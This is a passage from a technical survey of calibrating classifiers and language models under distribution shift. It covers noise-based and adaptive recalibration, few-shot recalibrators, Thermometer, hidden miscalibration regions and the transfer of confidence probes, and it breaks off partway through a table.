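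A calibration map based only on the score must assign the same confidence to clean and noisy images that get the same score. Suppose answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time on clean images and 40% on noisy ones, and the pool contains equal numbers of each. The calibrator then lowers 0.8 to 0.6. If the target is only slightly harder than the clean source, with 75% accuracy at that score, the new map is 15 points too low, while a map fitted on clean data would be only 5 points too high.

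Isotonic regression also needs a lot of data here. It adjusts each class separately, so it can change which class ranks first, and it reduced accuracy substantially when validation sets were small. The group recommends it for large validation sets, and recommends a variant that preserves accuracy when the model's answers must stay the same.

### The adaptive calibrator ensemble

The noisy calibrator is the same for every target. In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) adapt the correction to each test set by estimating its difficulty, which they define as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. Their 25,000 calibration images from ImageNet had a difficulty of 0.27 for the network ResNet-152, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 79%.

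Their method needs an easy and a hard calibration set. The easy one is the original data. For the hard one they keep all the wrong answers, about 5,350, and a random tenth as many right answers, which gives an accuracy of 9%. They fit a calibrator on each set and average the two corrected sets of logits. For temperature scaling this amounts to

1/T = α / T_easy + (1 − α) / T_hard

α = average confidence on the test set / average confidence on the original calibration set

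Suppose T_easy is 1.25 and T_hard is 5. If average confidence falls from 0.8 on the calibration set to 0.6 on the test set, α is 0.75, so 1/T = 0.75 · 0.8 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.65 and T is about 1.54. The method needs unlabelled target inputs to measure average confidence, but batches of 64 images gave about the same calibration error as the full test set.

Dropping right answers at random makes the hard set an extreme case of label shift in correctness. By the odds formula, going from 79% to 9% accuracy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.027, which turns a calibrated confidence of 0.99 into 0.73. Images that are hard in practice usually lower the model's scores too, so the hard calibrator alone would often overcorrect.

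The method's main weakness is that α measures confidence, not accuracy. If a shift makes the model less accurate but no less confident, α stays near 1 and the method changes nothing. If confidence falls exactly as much as accuracy, the scores need no further correction, but α falls and the method lowers them anyway. Zou and colleagues' results include an example of the first problem. As a fraction of its confidence on the calibration set, ResNet-152's confidence was 0.64 on black-and-white sketches and 0.68 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older model misclassified them. Its calibration error before correction was 25% on the sketches and 51% on ImageNet-A, so α was slightly higher where the model was far more overconfident. On ImageNet-A, temperature scaling left a calibration error of 42.6%, which the ensemble reduced only to 38.1%.

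On artificial corruptions, where confidence tends to fall with severity, the ensemble did better. This table gives ResNet-152's ECE on corrupted ImageNet images.

| Severity | No correction | Temperature, clean data | Temperature, noisy data | Temperature, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 2.5% | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 2.8% | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 3.8% | 7.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 3.1% |
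| 5 | 15.5% | 7.7% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

Temperature scaling fitted on noisy data beat temperature scaling fitted on clean data only at the highest severity, and its average error over the five levels was higher (7.2% against 4.4%). The comparison comes from the group that proposed the ensemble, but it is consistent with the worse in-domain calibration that Tomani and colleagues had reported. Either method can have the lower average error over many corruptions, depending on how many of them are severe.

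### Density-aware calibration

A test set often mixes easy and hard inputs, and a single temperature treats them all alike. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, instead give each input its own temperature. They expect a network to be less reliable on inputs that lie far from its training data, and they measure that distance in the network's hidden layers:

T(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_L s_L

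Here s₁ is the distance, in layer 1, from the input's feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training examples, and s₂ to s_L are the corresponding distances in the other layers. The value of k ranges from 10 to 200, depending on the dataset. The weights w₁ to w_L can't be negative, so a greater distance never lowers the temperature. Suppose there is one layer, with w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 2. An input at distance 0.5 gets a temperature of 1 and keeps its score. An input at distance 1 gets a temperature of 2, which lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.75 if there are two classes.

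The weights come from unperturbed validation data. This can work because such data includes some unusual images, and the fitted line extrapolates from these to more unusual ones. A second calibrator, such as temperature scaling or isotonic regression, then processes the rescaled logits.

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues tested 12 combinations of network and dataset on 18 corruptions. The table gives the ECE for some of the ImageNet networks, averaged over all corruptions and over severities from 0 (clean) to 5.

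| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Density-aware, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| DenseNet-169 | 13.3% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Xception | 30.5% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| BiT-M | 11.7% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| ViT-Base | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Calibration on clean images changed little and sometimes improved. The gains under shift had exceptions. For one network on CIFAR-100, adding the density step to a flexible calibrator raised the error from 11.0% to 15.0%. Larger validation sets improved calibration on clean images but worsened it under heavy corruption. The group attributes this to overfitting to the source domain, a risk for any method that learns about distant inputs from nearby ones.

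Distance is only a proxy for difficulty. An easy image in an unfamiliar style can lie far from the training data, and the formula then lowers its score unnecessarily. The formula also ignores the neighbours' labels, for which *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024), which applies the method to text models, criticises it. If an input lies close to training examples that mostly belong to a different class from the predicted one, the prediction is probably doubtful, but the temperature stays low.

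### Do the gains hold on natural shifts?

Most of these results come from artificial corruptions. Zou and colleagues also tested natural images, using a spline calibrator, which fits a smooth curve to the scores. ImageNet-V2 has several versions that differ in how its creators selected the photographs, and version C is easier than version A. The renditions are artistic depictions of ImageNet objects. These are the ECE values for ResNet-152:

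| Test images | No correction | Spline, clean data | Spline, noisy data | Spline, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, version A | 9.5% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet-V2, version C | 4.3% | 1.3% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| Sketches | 24.6% | 19.6% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Renditions | 17.9% | 13.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.9% | 45.4% | 32.4% | 31.1% |

Fitting calibrators on noisy photographs made calibration much better on sketches and renditions, though neither looks like a noisy photograph. On version C of ImageNet-V2, which consists of ordinary photographs, it more than doubled the calibration error compared with no correction. The noise seems to imitate a large fall in accuracy, and so to help when accuracy also falls sharply on the target data. This would also explain an earlier result on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects from unusual angles and against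 new backgrounds. These photographs are hard for ImageNet models, and Tomani, Gruber and colleagues found that noise improved every calibrator they tried on them.

The type of perturbation may still matter. When that group fitted temperature scaling on data with blur, spatter, speckle noise and changes in colour saturation instead of Gaussian noise, its error for one CIFAR-10 network rose from 5.3% to 10.2%, compared with 15.8% when fitted on clean data. They conclude that Gaussian noise represents shifts in general better than specific corruptions do. But they had tuned the Gaussian noise to cover every accuracy level down to chance, and most of their test distortions also lowered accuracy to chance, so the range of difficulty could explain the result just as well as the type of noise could.

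Density-aware calibration, a distance-based method, had mixed results under the natural shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues tested, despite its consistent gains elsewhere. Adding photographs of textures to the calibration set helped more reliably, and for most calibrators and datasets it worked best when the textures made up about a tenth of the set. The benefit did not depend on how closely the textures resembled the task's images. None of the task's classes is correct for a texture, so these photographs probably help as noise does, by exposing the calibrator to predictions that deserve little confidence.

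Image generators are another source of calibration data. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) used images generated from class names to calibrate models that classify images by comparing them with text. The class name serves as each image's label, so no one has to annotate the images. Calibration worked less well when the names were coarser than the target's classes, because the synthetic images then differed from the target in both style and level of detail.

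### Why text is harder to perturb

Perturbing an image usually leaves its label correct, as when noise is added to a photograph of a dog, although turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. But a small change to a text can change the correct answer. Deleting one character turns "Who was the 17th US president?" into a question about the 7th, which changes the answer from Andrew Johnson to Andrew Jackson. Removing "not" from a multiple-choice question or altering a number in an arithmetic problem also changes the answer, and deleting a sentence can leave a question with no answer.

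Labels that are wrong because an edit changed the correct answer can make a calibrated model appear overconfident. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the edited questions that it answers with a confidence of 0.8, and that the edits changed the correct answer to a quarter of them. If its answers to that quarter never match the old labels, its measured accuracy is 0.75 · 0.8 = 60%. The calibrator then lowers 0.8 to 0.6, although the model was already calibrated. Searching for edits that bring accuracy down to a chosen level, as Tomani, Gruber and colleagues did with noise, would make this worse, because edits that invalidate the labels reduce measured accuracy most efficiently.

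Paraphrases and minor typing errors usually preserve the answer, but they may not make a question much harder for a capable model, and a calibration set has to include questions the model gets wrong to be useful. In some fields, a program can make questions harder and keep the labels correct, for example by putting longer numbers in an arithmetic problem and recomputing the answer. This doesn't work for questions about law or history.

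There seems to be little published work on fitting calibrators on perturbed text, and the closest studies do something different. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reports improved calibration for question-answering models from several methods, including adding text to the input and paraphrasing the candidate answers. These changes are meant to adjust the model's confidence, not to imitate a new domain. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) trains a calibrator on source questions and questions from another known domain to prepare it for a third, unknown one. This resembles adding texture photographs to the calibration set, but the additional questions are real and have reliable answers.

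*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) relies more on synthetic data. The method uses an existing dataset, without its correct answers, to generate training examples, each with a question, an answer and a confidence value. It then trains the model to give that confidence when asked whether its answer is correct. This avoids outdated labels, but confidence values derived from a model's own outputs can repeat the model's systematic errors. The method also changes the model itself, so it isn't recalibration in the usual sense.

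*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) may be the nearest equivalent to adding noise. It addresses cases where a model is confident on all the available data, so a calibrator has no uncertain answers to learn from. The researchers modify the model to make it artificially uncertain, then apply what they learn from it to the original model. Modifying the model instead of the questions keeps every label correct, but it relies on a different assumption, that the modified model's uncertainty on easy questions resembles the original model's uncertainty on hard ones.

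## Predicting a new domain's calibration map from a few unlabelled examples

A language model can be well calibrated over a broad collection of questions but badly calibrated on most of the subjects in it. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-65B, an open model from 2023, had a lower ECE on all 57 MMLU subjects together than on most of them separately. In their five-subject illustration, the combined ECE was 0.02, and the ECE for virology alone was 250% higher, or about 0.07.

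Calibration errors in different domains can cancel when the data are combined, as they did for one of Yu and colleagues' image classifiers. For example, answers given with 0.7 confidence might be right 55% of the time in maths and 85% of the time in history. An equal mix of the two is right 70% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated, but someone who asks only about maths gets answers that are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

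Sampling noise probably explains part of the gap. MMLU's smallest subjects have about 100 questions, few enough for even a perfectly calibrated model to have a measured ECE of about 0.10 over ten bins. An error of 0.07 on one subject therefore isn't strong evidence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples distort the MMLU curves, but they report the same pattern on XNLI, which has more examples per domain. In XNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the examples cover ten genres in 15 languages.

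Fitting a calibrator for each subject would require labels from that subject. Unlabelled questions are much easier to get. For example, the first few questions in a user's session already indicate the subject.

### The few-shot recalibrator

Li and colleagues train a second model that takes a few unlabelled questions from a slice (a narrower distribution inside a broad one) and outputs a calibration map for that slice. The training data has to be labelled and sorted into domains, and each training example is made as follows:

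1. Draw a random number of domains, five on average, and random proportions for them, such as 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology.
2. Sample labelled questions from this mixture, run the language model on them and use the labels to compute the slice's precision curve.
3. Pick k of the questions, without their labels, as the input. The main experiments use k = 20.
4. Train the recalibrator to predict the curve from these k questions.

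Mixing a few dozen domains can produce any number of slices. The group generated 20,000 slices for training and 2,000 for testing, and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as the recalibrator.

A precision curve gives the accuracy of all answers above a confidence threshold c:

prec(c) = P(correct | confidence > c)

In the earlier example of 100 answers, 40 of the 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right, as are 30 of the 50 with a confidence of 0.6. The precision is 70/100 = 0.7 above a threshold of 0.5, and 40/50 = 0.8 above a threshold of 0.8. The recalibrator predicts the precision at ten thresholds (0.1, 0.2, ..., 1) and joins the points with straight lines.

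Li and colleagues chose this target because, unlike a calibration curve, it needs no bins. It also gives a threshold directly. To get a precision of 80% in the example, the system would answer only when its confidence is above 0.8.

Reducing calibration error takes one more step. If count(c) is the number of answers with a confidence above c, the accuracy in a bin between l and r is

[prec(l) · count(l) − prec(r) · count(r)] / [count(l) − count(r)]

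For the bin from 0.5 to 0.8, this gives (0.7 · 100 − 0.8 · 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6, the correct value. The counts come from the model's confidence scores on the slice and need no labels. However, the subtraction can magnify errors. If the predicted precision above 0.5 were 0.75 instead of 0.7, the estimated accuracy in this bin would be 0.7, so an error of 5 points would become one of 10.

The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true precision, multiplied by 5 when the prediction is too high, because an overestimate leads to a threshold that lets through too many wrong answers, while an underestimate only leads to unnecessary abstentions. Suppose that, given the 20 questions, the true precision is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9. Predicting 0.85 would minimize the expected value of an ordinary squared loss, but predicting about 0.82 minimizes it for this one.

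### Calibration error and target precision

The table gives the average ECE on the test slices. PaLM2-Large is a Google model from 2023. The pooled temperature and pooled curve come from all training domains together, and the last column uses each slice's own labels.

| Model and questions | No correction | Pooled T | Pooled curve | T from 20 labels | Few-shot recalibrator | True curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
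| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.082 | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.120 | 0.074 | 0.016 |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.094 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| PaLM2-Large, new XNLI domains | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.011 |

The recalibrator had the lowest error of the practical methods in every row, but it removed only a small part of PaLM2-Large's error. On MMLU, the model was better calibrated without the recalibrator on 38% of the slices. On new XNLI domains, the recalibrator's error was 0.003 lower than the pooled curve's, and the pooled curve did better on 45% of the slices.

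The comparison with 20 labels could also have made better use of the labels. Li and colleagues chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on those 20 answers, but binned ECE on so few answers is mostly noise. Minimising log loss would probably have given a better temperature.

For target precision, they measured how often the chosen threshold reached at least 90% precision on the slice. The table gives this success rate, followed by recall, the share of correct answers that the threshold keeps. The domain-averaged curve is the plain average of all domains' precision curves.

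| Model and questions | Pooled curve | Domain-averaged curve | Curve from 20 labels | Few-shot recalibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.64 / 0.88 | 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.47 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.80 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.59 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.89 / 0.39 |
| LLaMA-30B, MMLU | 0.58 / 0.36 | 0.72 / 0.32 | 0.34 / 0.42 | 0.68 / 0.26 |
| PaLM2-Large, new XNLI domains | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.43 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.67 |

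These success rates overstate how much the recalibrator learns about each slice, because any method can succeed more often by choosing higher thresholds. With a target of 95% for LLaMA-65B, the domain-averaged curve succeeded on 99% of slices but kept only 2% of the correct answers. When Li and colleagues trained the PaLM2-Large recalibrator with an ordinary squared loss, its success rate on MMLU fell from 0.85 to 0.68, barely above the pooled curve. Most of the improvement over the pooled curve therefore came from deliberately cautious thresholds, which a safety margin added to the pooled curve could also provide. For LLaMA-30B, the domain-averaged curve had a higher success rate and higher recall than the recalibrator.

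Penalizing both wrong answers and abstentions allows a fairer comparison. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for an abstention, PaLM2-Large's average penalty on MMLU was 0.169 with the pooled curve, 0.157 with the recalibrator and 0.150 with the true curve. The recalibrator thus achieved almost two thirds of the reduction possible with the true curve. On XNLI, the corresponding penalties were 0.206, 0.202 and 0.192, so it achieved less than a third.

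Five unlabelled questions worked nearly as well as 20, with a success rate of 0.81 on MMLU. The number of domains in a slice also made little difference.

All these tests use questions with a fixed set of answers, and Li and colleagues say their method can't handle open-ended responses. The tests also use base models that are more than three years old.

### Why a few unlabelled questions can be enough

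The accuracy information comes from the labelled training domains, and the new questions only indicate which of those domains the slice resembles. For an exact mixture of known domains, one could write the precision curve down. If α_d is the share of domain d in the slice and n_d(c) is the share of that domain's answers with a confidence above c, then

prec(c) = Σ_d α_d · n_d(c) · prec_d(c) / Σ_d α_d · n_d(c)

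Everything except the shares α_d is known from the training data.

Suppose a slice is half subject A and half subject B. On A, 80% of the answers score above some threshold, with a precision of 0.95. On B, 40% do, with a precision of 0.7. The slice's precision above the threshold is then (0.5 · 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.5 · 0.4 · 0.7) / 0.6 ≈ 0.87. A sample of 20 questions might easily suggest that A's share is 39% or 61% instead of 50%, but the estimate would only change to 0.84 or 0.89. With 20 labelled answers and no other knowledge, we would have to estimate the precision from the roughly 12 answers above the threshold, with a standard error of 10 points. This is how 20 unlabelled questions can be more useful than 20 labelled ones.

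The recalibrator assumes that new slices resemble the training mixtures, so that the model has similar accuracy on questions that look alike. Because it makes this assumption, the method doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab's impossibility result, which does not rule out methods that make assumptions about the target. Conditional shift, such as a new grading rule, would break the assumption without visibly changing the unlabelled questions.

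The experiments mostly test cases where the assumption holds. The MMLU test slices are new mixtures of subjects that also occur in training. For XNLI, Li and colleagues held out ten of the 150 combinations of genre and language. Each genre occurs in 15 languages, so every test genre also appeared in the training data in at least five languages.

### Thermometer

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, predict a single temperature for the new task instead of a whole curve. Their test is stricter because it leaves out entire subjects. Their method, also called Thermometer, adds a small network ψ that takes the language model's last-layer features φ(x) for a question and outputs a positive number. The temperature for a task k with n questions is the average of these outputs:

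Tₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ψ(φ(xᵢ))

Training uses labelled data from many tasks and minimises

−Σₖ [ Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, Tₖ) + λ ln p₀(Tₖ) ]

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ, Tₖ) is the probability of the correct answer after dividing the logits by Tₖ. The density p₀ peaks at 1 and discourages extreme temperatures, but its weight λ is only 0.01. For a new task, the method averages the network's outputs on unlabelled questions.

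Thermometer trains a nonlinear network directly on the log loss of all tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues' multi-domain temperature scaling uses a linear regression on separately fitted temperatures. The network has three parallel two-layer branches and a final layer that combines their outputs. The features for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, an instruction-tuned open model from 2023, have 4,096 dimensions, and the network has about 6 million parameters. The network slows the language model by about 0.5%.

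The averaging comes from a probabilistic model in which each question gives a Gaussian estimate of the task's temperature, centred on the network's output, with a fixed variance ε. Multiplying n such Gaussians gives another Gaussian, centred on the average output, with variance ε/n. With ε = 0.01 and the 1,533 questions in MMLU's professional law subject, the standard deviation is about 0.003. This standard deviation measures only how precisely the average is known. If the network's outputs are all too low for a new kind of task, averaging over more questions doesn't correct them. The bound that Shen and colleagues prove on the loss of calibration from using too few questions has the same limitation.

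They tested on three collections. For MMLU and for 23 multiple-choice datasets from BIG-bench, whose tasks are very diverse, they trained on all tasks but one and tested on the one left out. For MRQA, which consists of reading-comprehension datasets with free-text answers, they trained on six datasets and tested on six others. FLAN-T5-XL is an older model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average ECE.

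| Model and tasks | No correction | Pooled T | Thermometer | T from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MRQA | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |

For LLaMA-2-Chat on MMLU, Thermometer reduced the ECE on all 57 subjects compared with no correction, and on average it came close to the temperature fitted on target labels. A pooled temperature achieved most of the reduction because the model was overconfident nearly everywhere. Thermometer's additional gain on proper losses was small, with a Brier score of 0.162 against 0.166 for the pooled temperature. PaLM2-Large had no such common error on MMLU, so a pooled temperature did not help it.

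On BIG-bench, Thermometer was no better than a pooled temperature for LLaMA-2-Chat, and some of its predicted temperatures were far from the best ones. The tasks range from arithmetic to recognising digits drawn with text characters, so the other 22 tasks may include nothing similar to the one left out. But Thermometer improved FLAN-T5-XL's calibration a lot on the same tasks, with a lower ECE than the pooled temperature on 20 of the 23, so the variety of tasks alone can't explain the failure. Shen and colleagues claim only that the method works without retraining on "a similar but new task".

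On the free-text questions, Thermometer beat the pooled temperature on four of the six datasets, but both had more than twice the error of a temperature fitted on target labels. The method prompts the model to say whether its own answer is correct and calibrates the probability of "yes". The grading was lenient, counting an answer as correct if it shared even one word with the reference.

Other experiments on MMLU show what the network needs:

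- **Training tasks:** calibration improved sharply between five and ten training subjects and slowly after that.
- **Unlabelled questions:** ECE was 0.081 with one question, 0.074 with 16 and 0.078 with 128.
- **Nonlinearity:** a purely linear predictor had an ECE of 0.102.

The second result suggests that the outputs vary little within a subject. Giving every question its own temperature was slightly worse than using the average. The predicted temperatures also improved the calibration of the larger 13B and 70B models in the same family, so those models didn't need their own predictor.

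Thermometer beat temperature scaling fitted on target labels when fewer than about 30 labels were available. With more labels, fitting on the target works better, and *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) recommends fitting a separate temperature for each task on a small labelled set.

### Other ways to use unlabelled target questions

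*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) adapts Thermometer's temperature predictor for models that improve themselves. Other recent work uses no labelled training domains and gets its information about accuracy from the models instead.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that a base model, trained only to predict text, is often better calibrated than the same model after instruction tuning. So they run both models on unlabelled target questions and choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, if a question has two options, and the base model gives A a probability of 0.75 while the tuned model gives it 0.95, the best temperature is about 2.7.

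The method fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer, because a few disagreements would make it much too high. Suppose that on a question with two options, the base model gives A a probability of 0.7 but the tuned model gives B 0.95. No temperature can lower the tuned model's probability for B below 0.5, so the closest it can get to the base model's 0.3 is 0.5, which requires an infinite temperature.

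For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from 2025, the method reduced the average ECE over MMLU's subjects from 23.68% to 8.60%. Fitting a temperature on each subject's labels reduced it less, to 9.75%, possibly because some subjects have few labelled validation questions. The method can also recalibrate a model using an unrelated one. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.23% to 6.99%.

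The method needs no labels from any domain, but it assumes that the base model is calibrated on the target. Li and colleagues' results for LLaMA-65B, a base model, cast doubt on this assumption for narrow subjects. If the base model is 15 points overconfident in maths, the tuned model will inherit that error. The method also fits the temperature on the questions where the two models agree, and the tuned model may be less accurate on the others.

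The newest of these methods, *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), trains the language model itself on unlabelled target questions to improve both its accuracy and its stated confidence. On eight benchmarks in mathematics and factual question answering, the developers report that it reduced ECE for base models by an average of 70.8% relative to the starting error. They also report gains for models already calibrated on another domain, especially where that calibration transferred poorly. These are the developers' own results from October 2026. Because the method uses no target labels, the impossibility result applies to it too, and its success depends on whether the model's own outputs contain usable evidence about which answers are right.

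### Miscalibrated regions without a name

Predicting one map per slice helps only if the errors follow the slice boundaries. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for regions of overconfidence and underconfidence without using subjects or other known groups, whereas multicalibration requires someone to specify the groups.

Their method starts from the residual of each labelled answer, r = y − f(x), where f(x) is the confidence and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A small network converts the language model's hidden state for each prompt into a new vector φ(x). The estimated error at x is then a weighted average of the residuals of nearby training examples:

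δ(x) = Σᵢ Kᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ Kᵢ, with Kᵢ = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The network learns to maximise the average of δ(x)². In the maths and history example, the residuals at a confidence of 0.7 average −0.15 for maths and +0.15 for history. If the vectors mix the two subjects evenly, δ is near zero. If they separate the subjects, δ is −0.15 in one region and +0.15 in the other, and the average of δ² rises to 0.0225. A penalty for too few neighbours stops the network from isolating every example, which would make δ equal to the noise in single answers.

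On synthetic data with three clusters, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors, even though the overall calibration curve looked nearly correct. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on four datasets. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, at least one region had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. In these 18, the worst region contained 41% of the test examples on average.

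The clearest evidence that such regions differ from known groups comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired responses in which people marked the one they preferred, split into "helpful" and "harmless" parts. For Qwen3-8B, the method found regions with large errors in opposite directions that this split did not reveal.

A search for the worst region can find one with high error by chance, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the whole procedure with shuffled training labels on six of the combinations. The gap between the worst region's error and the overall error was larger with the real labels in all six. For Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, the gap was 0.124 with real labels and 0.025 with shuffled ones. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, it was 0.135 and 0.063, so part of that gap may come from the search itself.

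Correcting each answer's confidence score by the estimated local error improved calibration in both the overconfident and underconfident regions. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration but often made it worse in regions where it had been good. The comparison is biased towards the local correction because the same error estimates are used to define the regions and correct the scores.

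The recalibrator of Li and colleagues can't remove this kind of error when a region covers only part of a subject. It may correctly identify the subject from twenty algebra questions, but its predicted map still averages over the algebra questions on which the model is overconfident and those on which it is underconfident. A single predicted temperature has the same problem. The local correction avoids it but needs thousands of labelled examples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also drew their training and test examples at random from the same dataset, so it isn't known whether the regions stay the same in a new domain. The problem may also grow as models improve. In several of the model families, calibration errors varied more across inputs in the larger models, perhaps because their abilities had improved unevenly.

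## Transfer of learned confidence estimators between tasks

A calibrator's only input is the raw score, so two answers with the same score get the same confidence even if one is much more likely to be right. A learned confidence estimator is a model trained on graded answers to predict whether an answer is correct. Its input can include the question, the answer's text or the language model's hidden states (the vectors it computes internally for each token), so the estimator can give different confidences to two answers with the same raw score.

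On a new task, an estimator may no longer rank right answers above wrong ones, which shows up in AUROC. It may also keep the ranking but give probabilities that are too high or too low, which shows up in ECE. (The Brier score reflects both.) Suppose an estimator gives half of the answers a confidence of 0.9 and half a confidence of 0.3 on every task:

| Task | Right at 0.9 | Right at 0.3 | AUROC | ECE | Brier score after recalibration on the task's labels |
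|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | 90% | 30% | 0.81 | 0 | 0.15 |
| New task A | 70% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| New task B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

On task A, answers given a confidence of 0.9 are correct 70% of the time and answers given 0.3 are correct 10% of the time, so a calibrator that maps 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.1 fully corrects the confidence scores. On task B, half the answers are correct at every confidence level, so the best a calibrator can do is give every answer a confidence of 0.5, which is calibrated but useless for ranking. Errors in the level of confidence are therefore much easier to repair than errors in ranking, but many transfer experiments report only one of the two.

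### How the estimators work

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced two quantities that later work builds on. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" or "yes" when asked whether a particular answer is correct, and it needs no training. P(IK), short for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model can answer a question, based on the question alone. They trained the P(IK) predictor on a mixture of tasks, and its performance outside those tasks was weaker but still decent, according to the literature review in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Kapoor and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the whole language model on graded answers. According to the same review, they reported good performance on a couple of new datasets but did not test transfer systematically.

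A linear probe is much smaller. It takes the hidden state h from one layer at one token, usually near the end of the answer, and computes

confidence = σ(θ · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability. Fitting θ and b means minimising log loss on graded answers, plus a penalty on large coefficients. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, h contains 3,584 numbers. The language model has already computed them, so the probe adds almost no cost.

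A correctness model is a language model fine-tuned to judge other models' answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model received the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

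Some estimators make their prediction before the model answers. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the target is the model's expected accuracy on a question, so if 60 of 100 sampled answers are right, the target is 0.6. Such an estimator can learn which questions are hard for the model, but it can't check the model's answer.

### Does the ranking transfer?

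Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. Three of the seven contain general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). The others cover reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple arithmetic (SVAMP) and harder word problems (GSM8K). For Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among the three general-knowledge sets, but AUROC fell substantially for most other pairs. Results were similar for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, two other small models.

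They attribute this to the directions of the probes. The cosine similarity of two coefficient vectors θ is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They also trained probes with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The overlap between the remaining coefficients was under 15% for most pairs of tasks but over 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Across all pairs, cosine similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well AUROC was preserved in transfer.

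A correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and two probes with a cosine similarity of zero can still rank every answer the same way. This can happen when two of the numbers in h always rise and fall together, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. Hidden states contain many correlated numbers, so low similarity alone doesn't show that a probe will fail.

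Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues report a real case of this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026). They had Gemma 3 27B answer questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. A linear probe on the hidden state at the line break after the answer predicted whether Gemma would reply "yes". They trained one probe on TriviaQA and another on MNLI, which asks how two sentences are related, as XNLI does. On MNLI they used only the "neutral" items, because Gemma almost always endorsed its answers on the rest. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

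| Prediction | Within TriviaQA | Within MNLI | MNLI to TriviaQA | TriviaQA to MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
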